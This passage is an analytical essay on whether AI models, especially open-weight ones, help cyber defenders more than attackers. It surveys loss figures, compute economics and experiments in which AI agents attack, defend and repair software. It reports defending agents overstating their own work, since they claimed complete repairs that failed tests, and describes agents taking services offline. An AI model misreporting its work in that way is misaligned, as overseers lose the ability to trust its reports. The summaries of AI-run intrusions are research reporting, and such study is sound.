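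Loss figures are also uncertain. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts the losses victims reported to its complaint center at $20.9 billion for 2025. Fraud accounts for about 85% of that total, and ransomware for only $32 million. The FBI warns that the ransomware figure is artificially low because it usually leaves out lost business and repair costs, and because some victims report no amount. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes, about seven times the FBI's total, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026).

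The ratio therefore depends heavily on what one counts. The table divides Gartner's $213 billion by several candidates for 2025.

| Amount set against security spending | 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware payments | $0.82 billion | 260 to 1 |
| Ransomware payments and stolen cryptocurrency | $4.2 billion | 50 to 1 |
| Losses reported to the FBI | $20.9 billion | 10 to 1 |
| Illicit cryptocurrency laundered, all crimes | $82 billion | 2.6 to 1 |
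| Estimated true American losses | $148 billion | 1.4 to 1 |

The laundering figure also comes from Chainalysis, by way of Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026), and it covers far more than hacking. The two rows on losses compare the losses of mostly American victims with worldwide spending. They also include a lot of crime that security products do little to prevent. The FBI's largest category, at $8.6 billion, is investment fraud, in which people willingly send money to a fake investment scheme. A bank's fraud department might stop these payments, but a firewall won't, and Gartner's total doesn't measure what banks spend on preventing fraud. The second row is the fairest comparison for break-ins, but it could still be several times too high or too low.

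Whether 50 to 1 is enough depends on the offense-defense balance, which none of these figures measure. A large security budget is partly a sign of how much trouble attackers cause, since Gartner lists rising threats among the reasons for higher spending. In 2025 security spending grew by about 10%, while the number of ransomware attacks that gangs claimed grew by 50%. Yet only 28% of victims paid, a record low, and total payments barely changed. Defenders may be getting better at surviving attacks but not at preventing them, though one year's totals aren't enough to establish that.

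### People

About 5.5 million people worked in cybersecurity worldwide in 2024, according to ISC2, an association that certifies security workers. ASIS International's *Cyber Practitioners Look to Become More Strategic, Build Non-Technical Skill Sets* reports that ISC2 surveyed 15,852 practitioners and managers for its study, and that the workforce grew by 0.1% that year, down from 8.7% the year before.

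ISC2 also estimated that the world needed another 4.8 million security workers, as Computer Weekly's *Cyber workforce must almost double to meet global talent need* reported. The estimate is based on how many people respondents said their organizations needed, and security staff have a reason to want more colleagues. Still, by their own account, defenders had little more than half the people they needed. ISC2 stopped publishing the estimate in 2025 because respondents had come to consider a lack of skills a bigger problem than a lack of people, according to its *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025).

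There is no comparable survey of attackers. But if as many as half a million people broke into computers full time, defenders would still outnumber them eleven to one. There are reasons to think skilled intruders are scarcer than that. Murphy and Stone point out that well-paid software jobs attract people with the same abilities, and that police have repeatedly arrested those behind damaging attacks. They also cite research on the ransomware group Conti, whose job openings required considerable knowledge and training. Fraud takes less technical skill because it relies on persuading people. The FBI says criminal organizations in Southeast Asia run much of the cryptocurrency investment fraud and use trafficking victims as forced labor, so many of the people doing the work are not "bad actors" in the ordinary sense.

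The number of people on each side will matter less as models do more of the work. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, say the first documented ransomware operation run entirely by a language model came in July 2026. If such operations become reliable, attackers who are short of skilled people could buy more computing time instead. Defenders could ease their own shortage the same way.

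### Where the money goes

A bank's security budget protects the bank, but it does nothing for a nearby hospital unless the two share software or suppliers. Total security spending is therefore a poor measure of what attackers face, because they can look for the organization that spent least, as in the earlier arithmetic about dividing defenses among a thousand targets.

Murphy and Stone also cite Gartner's $213 billion, but add that spending is very uneven across organizations. A small group of firms, which they call leading-edge organizations, hire large security teams, follow current best practices and sometimes develop new ones. Most firms treat security as one priority among many. In a British government survey, only 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password to log in, and only 19% had given any staff security training in the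 past year. Many organizations lack the money to do better. SecurityInfoWatch's *Cybersecurity Skills Gaps Now Outpace Headcount Shortages, ISC2 Workforce Study Finds* reports that 33% of respondents to the 2025 survey said their organization lacked the budget to staff security properly, and 29% said it couldn't afford people with the skills it needed.

A firm's spending on security may be sensible from its own point of view. If the owners think an attack is unlikely, or that it would cost them little, they have no commercial reason to prevent it. Much of the damage falls on other people. When a shop loses its customers' passwords, customers who used the same passwords elsewhere suffer, and the shop rarely has to compensate them. So good actors can have plenty of money in total while each has a reason not to spend it on reducing some of the danger.

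Even a rich firm can fail to use its resources where they're needed. Equifax, the American credit-reporting company, had a security executive, a staffed technology department and regular audits when Chinese state hackers stole records on about 148 million Americans in 2017. An audit years earlier had found eight deficiencies in how the company managed software updates, but Equifax didn't carry out the auditors' recommendations, which included an accurate inventory of its systems. The attackers got in through one old web application that staff had overlooked, and the company took 76 days to notice them. An automatic inventory would probably have helped, but more money might not have.

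Firms tend to spend much more on security after an attack. That works when attacks are rare. If AI brought a wave of attacks on many firms at once, they would all compete for the same specialists, and Murphy and Stone expect a severe shortage. Even firms with plenty of money would then improve their defenses slowly.

Better AI for defenders could make this unevenness more dangerous. A large company can give its security team the best model available and enough staff to act on what it finds. A three-person company or a local school may have no one assigned to read the results. Average security could improve while the worst-protected organizations, with the same defenses as before, faced better-equipped attackers. Anyone who predicts that good AI will protect "us" therefore has to explain how it would protect these organizations.

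### Companies that defend everyone at once

The best reply is that a few rich companies already protect most of the school's computers. The school probably uses an operating system from Microsoft, Apple or Google, a browser from one of the same companies, and a cloud email service. When one of those companies fixes a flaw, it does so for hundreds of millions of users. A small organization that moves its files to a large cloud provider also gets part of a security operation it could never afford.

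Murphy and Stone are pessimistic about ordinary firms, but they accept that those firms get some benefit from this investment. In one case they describe, Google used AI to find a flaw that human reviewers had missed in SQLite, a widely used database software. The developers fixed it before it reached the public. Google does not own SQLite, so its money protected people who had never bought anything from Google. Some leading firms run research programs dedicated to finding flaws in other companies' software.

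This is the shared defense from the earlier worked example, and it makes the reply much stronger. The concentration of money in a few firms, which looked like a weakness, helps defenders when those firms maintain what everyone else uses. A dollar Microsoft spends securing Windows may protect a small clinic more than a dollar the clinic spends on its own security.

This protection covers only what the large companies control. Many organizations run programs they wrote themselves, or have set up their systems in ways nobody else has. Software built into equipment can also fall outside it. In 2014 researchers found a flaw called Heartbleed in OpenSSL, software that encrypts internet connections. Owners of web servers could install the simple fix quickly. But OpenSSL was also inside products such as industrial control systems, whose users had to wait for each manufacturer to build and test a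 new version. That took weeks, and users never got one if the manufacturer had gone out of business.

Concentration also makes the large companies more attractive to attackers. A successful attack on one of them can affect millions or billions of people, and governments attack them often. In 2023, hackers affiliated with the Chinese government broke into Microsoft, one of the richest defenders in the world. An American government review partly blamed the company's "inadequate" security culture.

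If a few companies do most of the useful work, a developer could give them access to the model without publishing the weights. The reply about shared defense therefore supports the claim that defenders can cope with an open model better than it supports the claim that they need one. Open weights would matter more to the defenders with the least money, such as a clinic with its own software or a manufacturer with an old product.

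### Computing power

Two large desktop computers can hold Muse Spark Open, so a criminal can run a strong open model without a data center. Smaller models may be enough for some attacks. Happe and colleagues write that programs that break into systems on their own needed the best closed models until recently, but that newer research indicates small models running on local hardware can achieve competitive results. They contrast this with biology, where doing harm first requires an expensive laboratory, while starting to use an existing language model costs very little.

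Defenders have much more computing power than attackers, but attackers can still get enough for their purposes. Running many copies of a model quickly takes specialized servers, which an attacker can rent. If a suitable server costs $30 an hour, an invented but plausible price, renting it for a year would cost about $263,000. One percent of the $820 million in ransomware payments would pay for 31 servers for a year. That is negligible for a large cloud company but a lot for a gang that used to depend on a dozen skilled people.

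Attackers can also steal computing power, so they aren't limited to the machines they own or rent. Criminals have long broken into other people's cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency at the owner's expense, and they could use a hijacked account with the right chips to run a model instead. A network of hacked home computers would be much less useful, because a large model needs its weights in fast memory on machines with quick connections between them. Both renting and stealing carry a risk of detection, since a cloud company may notice an odd customer or an unexpected bill.

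Extra compute helps a defender most when the work consists of many separate attempts. Suppose each run of a model has a 0.5% chance of finding a particular flaw, independently of other runs. The chance that at least one of n runs finds it is

1 − 0.995^n.

A company that makes 1,000 runs has a 99.3% chance of finding the flaw, and a criminal who makes 10 runs has a 4.9% chance. If the company searches first and fixes what it finds, the criminal's chance of ending up with a usable flaw falls to 4.9% of the remaining 0.7%, or about 0.03%. In this case, which is the most favorable to Zuckerberg's compute claim, both sides have identical models and the side with more hardware nearly always wins.

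Now suppose the flaw is in a small program that a volunteer maintains. The volunteer can afford 10 runs, but the criminal group makes 1,000 because thousands of companies use the program. The group has a 99.3% chance of finding the flaw and the volunteer has a 95.1% chance of missing it, so the group's chance of having a usable flaw is about 94%. Murphy and Stone warn about a similar situation, since a very small number of volunteers or underfunded developers often maintain software that runs on millions of systems. An attacker with a large budget for running models could come to understand many small pieces of software better than the people who wrote them. Defenders therefore need more compute on the particular program under attack, which a large company can provide if it chooses to examine that program.

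Even a defender who does look for flaws may not find them by running a model more times, because real runs are not independent. A model that can't recognize a certain kind of flaw will miss it however many times it runs. A better model may then help more than extra copies of the same one. Happe and colleagues report that the success rate of Cochise, an automated hacking tool, rose 16- to 25-fold with a new generation of models released around November 2025.

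### When the large actor is the attacker

The ratio so far has treated attackers as people outside government, which is too generous to the premise. North Korea stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, roughly 59% of the total stolen, according to Chainalysis. That is nearly half of the $4.2 billion counted as attackers' income. North Korea is poor by most measures, but it is very large compared with a small business or a cryptocurrency exchange.

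Governments that defend also attack, sometimes with the same staff and tools. The WannaCry attackers used a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence agency, had known about for years. The agency could have told Microsoft, which would have protected every Windows user who installed the fix. Instead it kept the flaw secret, and may have used it. It warned Microsoft only after hackers had obtained its exploit, which they leaked publicly. WannaCry followed the leak, and investigators attributed it to North Korea. A count of good actors' resources would have included the agency's budget, although some of that money paid for an exploit that was later used to shut down other people's computers.

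Hamza Tariq Chaudhry was therefore right when he objected, in response to Zuckerberg's 2024 letter, that not all large actors are benevolent. Chaudhry, who comes from Pakistan, also said in TIME that AI-powered cyberattacks and disinformation are a much greater danger to countries with young institutions and few resources. The worldwide total of $213 billion does not show that difference. A poor country's ministry may face a foreign intelligence service with many times its budget, and American companies' spending helps the ministry only where it uses their products.

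Zuckerberg argued in the 2024 letter that secrecy wouldn't keep models from states, because China is good at espionage and most technology companies are far from secure enough to stop it. He said that if models were closed, a few big companies and America's adversaries would have the leading ones, while universities and small businesses went without. Andrea Miotti, who directs the campaign group Control AI, replied that Zuckerberg's solution to theft was to "just give it to them for free". Miotti is right that stealing a model is harder and less certain than downloading one. But Zuckerberg's argument has become stronger since 2024, because the Chinese government can now use capable open models from Chinese companies.

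That supports the case for release, but not the claim that defenders have more computing power. In the 2026 essay that Meta published, Zuckerberg says the United States and its allies lead in chip design but are slower at building power plants and data centers, and he wants to keep the export controls that limit foreign companies' access to chips. By his account, then, the United States could lose its computing advantage over China, which makes that advantage weak support for a general rule that defenders have more.

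Proponents also reply that if large institutions can be dangerous, that is a reason to give everyone else strong models. Zuckerberg writes that people "check and balance the power of institutions including businesses and governments", and he thinks the most dangerous course would be for the leading AI companies to keep powerful models to themselves. Open weights are particularly useful here because a journalist or dissident can run a downloaded model without permission from a company that her government might pressure, and nobody can switch it off.

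This is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's argument about misuse, which relies on police and armies getting more intelligence than criminals from the same models because they have more compute. A government also has more compute than its critics, so if compute decides who wins, the critics lose too.

The two positions are compatible if institutions are strong enough to stop any one criminal group but too weak to overcome the public as a whole. Democracies try to maintain that balance, and their citizens can resist a government through courts, elections and newspapers without matching its computing power. A model that helps someone read a budget or prepare a lawsuit could strengthen those means of resistance. Wide distribution helps much less in states where the courts and newspapers are not free, which are the states Chaudhry was worried about.

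Zuckerberg acknowledges a constant tension between freedom and a government able to keep people safe, but some of his proposals conflict. He wants AI companies to give the government unfinished models early, which would widen its lead over everyone else. He also wants personal AI agents to have a private mode in which even Meta can't see what a user does. That would protect dissidents from surveillance, but it would also make it harder for Meta to help the police identify the "bad actors" he asks AI companies to look for.

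## Is the same model as useful for defense as for attack?

A model's ability to find flaws in a program is about equally useful to attackers and defenders, but exploiting a flaw and fixing it are different tasks. By late 2026 the best models could repair a good deal of software without help, though many of their repairs left attackers another way in or broke something the program was supposed to do. Defenders also have advantages, mostly because they control the system under attack. In most cases the model helps one side more than the other, and the results vary widely with the type of flaw and the model.

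### Two different jobs

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) explains why defense is harder than attack, using the example of a file server with a flaw that lets visitors read files outside the shared folder. An attacker needs only one place where the program handles a file path carelessly, while the defender has to find and fix every such place. The defender also can't turn off downloads, since the server exists to provide them.

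Mistakes also hurt defenders more than attackers. An attacker whose AI fails 99 times has lost only the money spent on those runs, but a defender whose AI takes a hospital's booking system offline may not be allowed to use the AI again. Defenders therefore want a person to check the AI's changes, which takes time, while a criminal can let an agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out a task by itself) run unsupervised. Happe and colleagues point out that requiring human approval protects well-meaning users from accidents but doesn't restrain criminals, who can just approve their own attacks.

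Modern browsers and phones have several layers of protection, though, so one flaw may not be enough. An attacker may need to combine several into a sequence that works reliably and that nobody notices. This is why brokers pay so much for such sequences. In 2024 one broker publicly offered $5 million to $7 million for ways into an iPhone, according to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026). The paper also describes an experiment in which Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to exploit flaws in Firefox. This produced two crude exploits, which worked only in a test version of the browser with some security features removed.

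Pesoli and colleagues list things that defenders have and outsiders often lack: the software's full build system, its tests, knowledge of how people use it, and the authority to release a fix. A company's staff can also read its source code and internal records, while an attacker may have to guess at both. This advantage is smaller for open-source software, whose code everyone can read.

A defender can also change the design so that a whole class of attack stops working. Mozilla had changed how Firefox protects certain internal objects. When its engineers later read the logs of AI models searching for flaws, they saw the models repeatedly try an escape route that this change had closed. The engineers didn't have to find each flaw that might have led to that route. An attacker can't use a model to do anything equivalent, because he has to work with the system as he finds it.

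### Contests between AI attackers and AI defenders

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) had AI agents attack and defend at the same time in 23 matches on Hack The Box, a training platform for hackers. In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical computers with security flaws. Each team had one agent to attack the opponent's computer and another to protect its own, and all the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent had an administrator's login, while the attacking agent knew only the other computer's address.

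Whether defending agents succeeded more often than attacking agents depended on how the researchers defined a successful defense. Defending agents patched at least one flaw in 25 of 46 cases (54.3%), while attacking agents broke in 13 times (28.3%). If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would appear by chance only about 2% of the time. When the researchers counted a defense as successful only if the computer's services also stayed available throughout, successes fell to 11 (23.9%). When they also required that no attacker had got in, successes fell to 7 (15.2%).

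The defending agents often caused the outages themselves by changing settings that were already correct, such as those for remote login, and people had to redirect them. A defender has to keep criminals out without locking out the staff.

With the stricter definitions, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between attack and defense, but this doesn't show that the two are equal. For defense with services kept running, the attackers could have been anywhere from about 14 percentage points behind to 22 points ahead. Under the strictest measure, defenders still get credit when the attacking agent simply failed to find a way in. Twelve of the matches were draws, and in the most common outcome neither side captured anything.

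The 15-minute limit probably held the attackers back. Breaking in is only the first step, and one agent found a way to gain full control of a computer but captured none of the hidden files that earned points. Real intruders often have weeks. But real defenders also have more time to test a patch, and they can undo a bad one. The researchers don't claim that the results carry over to ordinary companies with old systems. Several of them work at Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software they tested, and their paper urges defenders to adopt open-source tools of this kind.

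Some of the same researchers ran longer contests on larger networks in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026). They used simulated company networks like those used to train security staff. They first ran an attacking agent with no defenders, then repeated the attack against defending agents. The attacker always ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model than the one in the earlier matches, and so did the defenders in the table below.

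| Simulated network | Attacker alone | Attacker against a defending AI |
|---|---|---|
| Small, 6 machines | Captured all 6 targets | Captured none |
| Large, 30 machines | Captured 20 of 30 targets | Captured none |
| Technology company | Controlled 11 of 13 machines in about 4 hours | Controlled 6 of 13 in about 12 hours |
| Hospital group and government agency | Controlled every machine after about 48 hours over several sessions | Controlled none in about 7 hours |

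The defenders did less well than the table suggests. On the 30-machine network, the defending agents stopped the attack by setting firewalls that made every server unreachable, which would count as a failure under the rules of the 15-minute matches. The bottom row also compares 48 hours of attack without defenders to seven hours with them. In two of the undefended sessions on that network, which lasted about four and ten hours, the attacker had gained control of only three machines, so the defenders contributed less than the drop from every machine to none suggests. In the last two rows, the defenders also had a 30-minute head start, passwords for every machine and a full map of the network.

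Still, some of that head start is realistic, because an owner knows his own network and can prepare before an attack. The experiment also shows the value of controlling the whole system. With a single defending agent on one of the 30 machines, the attacker captured between 18 and 21 targets, about as many as with no defense, because ten web servers had the same flaw and the attacker could use another server. A single agent with control of all 30 machines shut the attacker out for $1.31 in model fees.

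On the technology company's network, the defending agent used the same model as the attacker and had more information and a head start, but it lost because of one oversight. It changed the administrators' passwords and left the factory password on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in there, found the new passwords in the records of the defender's commands, and took over the network.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues got a result that favors defense more clearly with a smaller model, alias2-mini, which an organization can run on its own hardware. As an attacker, it captured nothing on the simulated networks of 2 to 30 machines. As a defender on two of those networks, it did exactly as well as Opus 4.6 at keeping out an Opus 4.6 attacker. If this held generally, a company could release a modest model that helped defenders a lot and attackers very little. But on the technology company's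 network, alias2-mini disabled its own login four hours in, and the attacker took 11 machines, as many as with no defender. The researchers had written the instructions for the larger model, which may have put the smaller one at a disadvantage.

### Can a model repair what it can break?

In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) had models exploit and repair the same flaws. Models may have seen the published fix for a well-known flaw during training, so the researchers built five test environments around flaws with no public fix. Some were real, still unpatched flaws that the researchers had reported privately. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1 with fixed tests, and a repair also had to leave the software working.

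Agents scored higher on repairs than on attacks in two environments and lower in three. In two of those three, no agent earned any credit for a repair. The results also varied greatly between models.

| Model | Average attack score | Average repair score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.13 | 0.23 |
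| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.04 | 0.22 |

The open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both did much better at attack than at repair, as did the closed Opus 5. This is some evidence against the claim that open models serve both sides equally. But the test covered only five environments, the researchers chose software they knew well, and a score of 0.5 on attack doesn't represent the same achievement as 0.5 on repair. The table supports only the modest conclusion that a model's skill at repair may not match its skill at attack.

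A model can also appear to favor defense because it is bad at attacking. Heldt and colleagues tested three models on 209 publicly known memory flaws, which are errors in how a program stores and reads data. GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 161 and repaired 175, so it seemed better suited to defense. GPT-5.5 exploited 201 and repaired 178. Switching to GPT-5.5 would therefore give an attacker 40 more working exploits and a defender three more repairs. A more capable model can help one side much more than the other, although one pair of models doesn't establish a trend and GPT-5.5 was already close to the maximum for attacks.

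For flaws in encryption, by contrast, repairs scored higher than attacks in both sets of tests, by 0.60 and 0.20 on average. A plausible reason is that a programmer can often fix weak encryption by substituting a standard method, while an attacker has to work out how to break the weak one.

Some repairs failed against a persistent attacker. In a separate experiment, Heldt and colleagues let the attacking agent read each patch and try again. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defending agent changed the code. But the attacker also won a round whenever the repair broke the program or didn't compile, and the researchers examined only five rounds closely enough to establish what happened to the patch. The rounds also continued the same sessions, so the 115 wins were not independent. A more informative result is that after a defending agent had stopped the original exploit, at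 least one other exploit still worked in 92 of 524 tests (about 18%), although some of those tests took place before the agent had finished its work.

Agents were also unreliable judges of their own repairs. In a sample of records from the five environments, agents claimed a complete repair 12 times, and 9 of those repairs did not get full marks. Zuckerberg expects the owners of small, neglected systems to secure them with their own AI, but unlike professionals, who can test a patch themselves, these owners may have only the agent's claim to rely on.

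*CWE-bench*, published in November 2026, gives a more favorable picture of repair. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues inserted flaws into real open-source programs to make 250 tasks. They didn't tell the agents what kind of flaw to look for, where it was or how many there were. An agent passed only if its patch blocked the researchers' exploits and left the program working. On a single attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 67% of the time and Meta's Muse Wonder 66%. Given four attempts, Opus 5.5 solved 79% of the tasks at least once. The three best agents together solved 226 of the 250 tasks, compared with 198 for the best one alone, so defenders gain from being able to use several models.

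Repair was also cheap. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, succeeded in 58% of single attempts at an average cost of 4 cents each, compared with $1.85 for Opus 5.5. Four attempts with DeepSeek cost about 16 cents and solved 74% of the tasks at least once, a larger share than Opus 5.5 solved in a single attempt. The low cost suits organizations with little money, and the results are good evidence that open models can be useful to defenders. However, the researchers had tests to identify the successful patch. A clinic without such tests wouldn't know which of four different patches to install.

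The two studies don't contradict each other. In *CWE-bench* the attacks were fixed in advance, whereas the attacking agent in the repeated contests could study each patch and adapt. The agents also differed, and Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues didn't measure attack, so we can't infer from their 67% which side gains more. They showed that models can find and fix many flaws without an expert to guide them, although a third of the best agent's single attempts left the program vulnerable or broken.

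### What a finished repair costs

Finding flaws used to be the expensive part of securing software, but Pesoli and colleagues argue that AI has made it cheap enough that other work is now the bottleneck. They divide the cost of a repair into generating reports of possible flaws, checking which are right, preparing a fix with tests, and having the software's maintainers review and release it. Proving how much damage a flaw could do is sometimes a further step. The cost per accepted repair is the sum of these costs divided by the number of reports that describe genuine flaws.

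Their clearest figures come from Firefox. In early 2026 Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to examine nearly 6,000 files of the browser's code and sent Mozilla 112 reports. Mozilla accepted 22 as security flaws and rated 14 of them highly severe, so there were about five reports to check for each security flaw. Pesoli and colleagues calculate that checking all 112 would cost between $5,600 and $56,000 if each report took an expert between half an hour and two hours at $100 to $250 an hour. They offer this as an illustration, because neither company published the hours spent.

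Cheaper searching might help attackers more than defenders, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose generating the 112 reports costs $10,000, checking each one costs $150, and repairing each genuine flaw and releasing the fix costs $1,500. The total is $59,800, or about $2,720 for each of the 22 repairs. If a new model makes the search ten times cheaper, the cost per repair falls to about $2,310, a saving of 15%. An attacker who does the same searching and checking but repairs nothing would see his cost per genuine flaw fall from about $1,220 to $810, a saving of about a third.

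But an attacker who has found a genuine flaw still has to turn it into a working attack. The prices for iPhone exploits suggest that this can cost far more than a repair. Making a step cheaper helps a side most when that step was a large share of its costs. AI may favor attackers if it only finds flaws, but it could favor defenders if it also checks reports and writes patches well. The four-cent repairs in *CWE-bench* suggest that the price of writing a patch is falling sharply too. Most of the remaining cost of a repair is the time of the people who have to understand the change and take responsibility for it.

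A well-funded defender can cope with this. Mozilla reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, had identified 271 flaws for a single version of Firefox. In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws from all sources. It could do so because it already had systems to run tests in parallel, discard duplicate reports, check patches and release them. The resource argument predicts this result for a rich defender with a strong model. However, Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview, so Mozilla needed a strong model but not open weights.

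A volunteer who maintains a small program has none of those resources. Each plausible report can take up an evening, even if it's wrong, because the volunteer has to trace unfamiliar code, try to reproduce the problem, and consider which users' software a fix might break. If thousands of well-meaning people run free models on the program and submit the output unchecked, they give the volunteer more reports to handle and no help handling them, so more good actors can make defense slower. Pesoli and colleagues propose that companies that depend on open-source software should pay for the checking and the patch before they contact the maintainer, and that people should measure success by accepted fixes per hour of the maintainer's time.

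### The case that attackers gain first

*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), by Potter and colleagues, makes the general case that AI favors attackers for now. One reason is that failure has different consequences for attackers and defenders. Another is that attackers want scale, which AI provides by replacing people, while defenders want reliability, which AI models still lack, so defenders hesitate to put AI in charge of critical systems. Potter and colleagues expect the imbalance to be worse in physical infrastructure, where an attacker can spread damage from one system to others. They think some forces and ways of building security could shift the balance.

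Later experiments support much of this argument. Defending agents took their own services offline and claimed to have fixed more than they had. But agents have quickly become more reliable, and the part of the argument based on their mistakes weakens as they improve. The difference in the consequences of failure will last longer, because an outage will always harm a hospital more than a failed attack harms a criminal.

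Defenders can reduce the problem by attacking their own systems first. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that only agents trained for offense can anticipate AI attackers at the necessary scale. An organization that runs such an agent on a copy of its own network can tolerate as many failures as an attacker can, and it sees the results first. But this requires a model that will carry out attacks, and developers are most nervous about releasing that kind of model.

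Experts seem to think AI models help attackers more than defenders. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites Potter and colleagues for early polling that suggests a growing consensus that the balance may favor attackers, at least in the short term. Polls are useful where measurements are scarce, but they record expectations, and this one predates the models that now do most of the repairing. Happe and colleagues (2026) reach the same short-term judgment, based on the low cost of attacking and the growing number of people who can do it. They think the same tools may eventually give small organizations security testing of a quality that only rich ones can buy today.

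Whether that happens depends partly on new software. If Lohn is right that AI will leave defenders with more products to protect, their repair work will grow along with their ability to do it. But AI could also write safer code, which would leave attackers fewer flaws to find. Counting how many old flaws a model can patch doesn't measure either effect.

### Would verified code settle the matter?

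The verifiably secure code that Zuckerberg expects from superintelligence is based on an old idea called formal verification. Programmers specify in a mathematical language exactly what a program must do, then prove that the code does it for every input, not just the ones a test would check. For example, they could prove that a file server never opens a file outside the shared folder, whatever a visitor types.

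If AI could write such proofs cheaply, it would help defenders more than attackers, who gain nothing from a proof except knowing where not to look. A separate program checks each step of a proof, so it would catch an agent that wrongly reported success, whereas a bad patch might go unnoticed. The side with more computing power would also benefit, because it could make thousands of attempts at a proof and keep any that passed.

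Proving software correct has taken too much work to be practical for most programs. The best-known example is seL4, the core of a small operating system, which has about 8,700 lines of C code. Its developers finished the main proof in 2009 after roughly 20 person-years of work. A modern browser has millions of lines. AI may reduce this work enormously, but in September 2026 the survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* said researchers still needed to develop automatic systems for proving that a patch is safe. It called provable superiority for defense the central scientific challenge in the field.

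A proof also guarantees only what the programmer wrote down. Suppose a bank proves that its software transfers money only when the account holder's password is correct. The proof still holds when a thief who has the password empties the account. Many serious flaws are like this, including the errors Pesoli and colleagues describe in rules about who may do what. Those rules depend on what the application is for. Somebody has to decide them before anyone can prove that the code follows them, and people often don't know exactly what they want until something goes wrong. A proof also depends on assumptions about the hardware and any other software the program relies on.

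Other attacks don't involve faulty code at all. When the attacking agent took over the simulated technology company with nobody defending, it used no software flaws and moved between machines with factory passwords, reused passwords and the administrators' own tools. The attack could have gone the same way even if every program on that network had come with a proof. In real incidents, exploited flaws were the way in for 20% of the breaches in Verizon's 2025 report and 33% of the cases where the security company Mandiant could identify the route, according to figures cited by Pesoli and colleagues. Closing off those routes with verified code would be a great achievement, but many of the remaining attackers would still have stolen passwords or a person they could trick.

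Today's downloadable models are good at finding software flaws and fairly good at patching them, but nobody has shown that they can prove the world's software safe.

### Fraud and impersonation

The difference between attack and defense is greater in fraud, because the target is a person, who can't be patched the way software can. Fraudsters want messages that sound as if they came from a bank, an employer or a relative, and language models are very good at writing them. Happe and colleagues reviewed misuse reports published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that attackers rarely used models for new kinds of attack. They mostly used them to speed up ordinary work, including writing messages designed to trick people. Groups that appear to work for governments also used models to support schemes in which a fake applicant gets a job at a company in order to break into it.

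Detecting fraudulent messages is a different task from writing them, and a model equally skilled at both doesn't help defenders and attackers equally. Suppose a company receives a million messages, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its AI detector performs impressively, catching 95% of the frauds and wrongly flagging only 1% of the honest messages. It stops 950 frauds but lets 50 through, and a fraudster may need only one to succeed. It also blocks 9,990 honest messages, so about eleven of every twelve messages it blocks are harmless. Staff who keep finding real invoices in the blocked folder will soon stop trusting the detector.

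Fake messages also get harder to detect as models improve, because they contain fewer spelling mistakes and odd phrases. If a fake is perfect, even a much better model can't distinguish it from an honest message by the text alone, so defenders need other information. An employee can call the supposed boss back on a number she already has. A bank can hold an unusual payment for a day, or notice that the recipient's account opened last week. These measures work well, but most of them depend on rules, records or patience, and the language model that the fraudster used would add little to any of them.

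Wide access to models could still help potential victims. An assistant that runs on a person's own phone could check messages and calls without sending them to a company, and could warn the user that a caller who claims to be a grandson and asks for gift cards fits the pattern of a common scam. Open weights make this private protection easier to build. It only works, however, if it is switched on during the call and the user believes the warning over a voice that sounds like the grandson's.

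## Do defenders put new models to use quickly enough?

A few large, well-staffed defenders put new models to use quickly enough. Organizations in general took longer to install patches in 2025 than in 2024, and by November 2026 open-source maintainers had fixed only a small share of the flaws AI had found in their software. Attackers don't seem to have gained much from these delays so far, but most of the measurements predate the strongest models of 2026.

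### How long attacks and repairs take

Publishing a flaw informs defenders and attackers at the same time. Releasing a patch does too, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. AI has made that work quick and cheap. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for roughly $2,000 each, according to Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*.

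Some attackers exploit flaws before anyone announces them. Google's researchers put the average time to exploit a flaw at 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). A negative number means that attacks begin, on average, before a patch exists. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives the estimate alongside findings from 500,000 hours of investigations by Mandiant, the part of Google that victims hire after a break-in, so the estimate probably reflects unusually serious cases. A handful of flaws that spies used secretly for months could also pull the average well below zero.

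The typical exploited flaw has been public for much longer. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, added 495 flaws to its list of exploited ones in the first half of 2026. Its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports a median of 80 days between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of an attack, down from 120 in 2025. A third of the flaws were in software for running websites, including many small add-ons.

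| Time from publication to first evidence of attack | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Publication day or earlier | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days | 75 | 15% |
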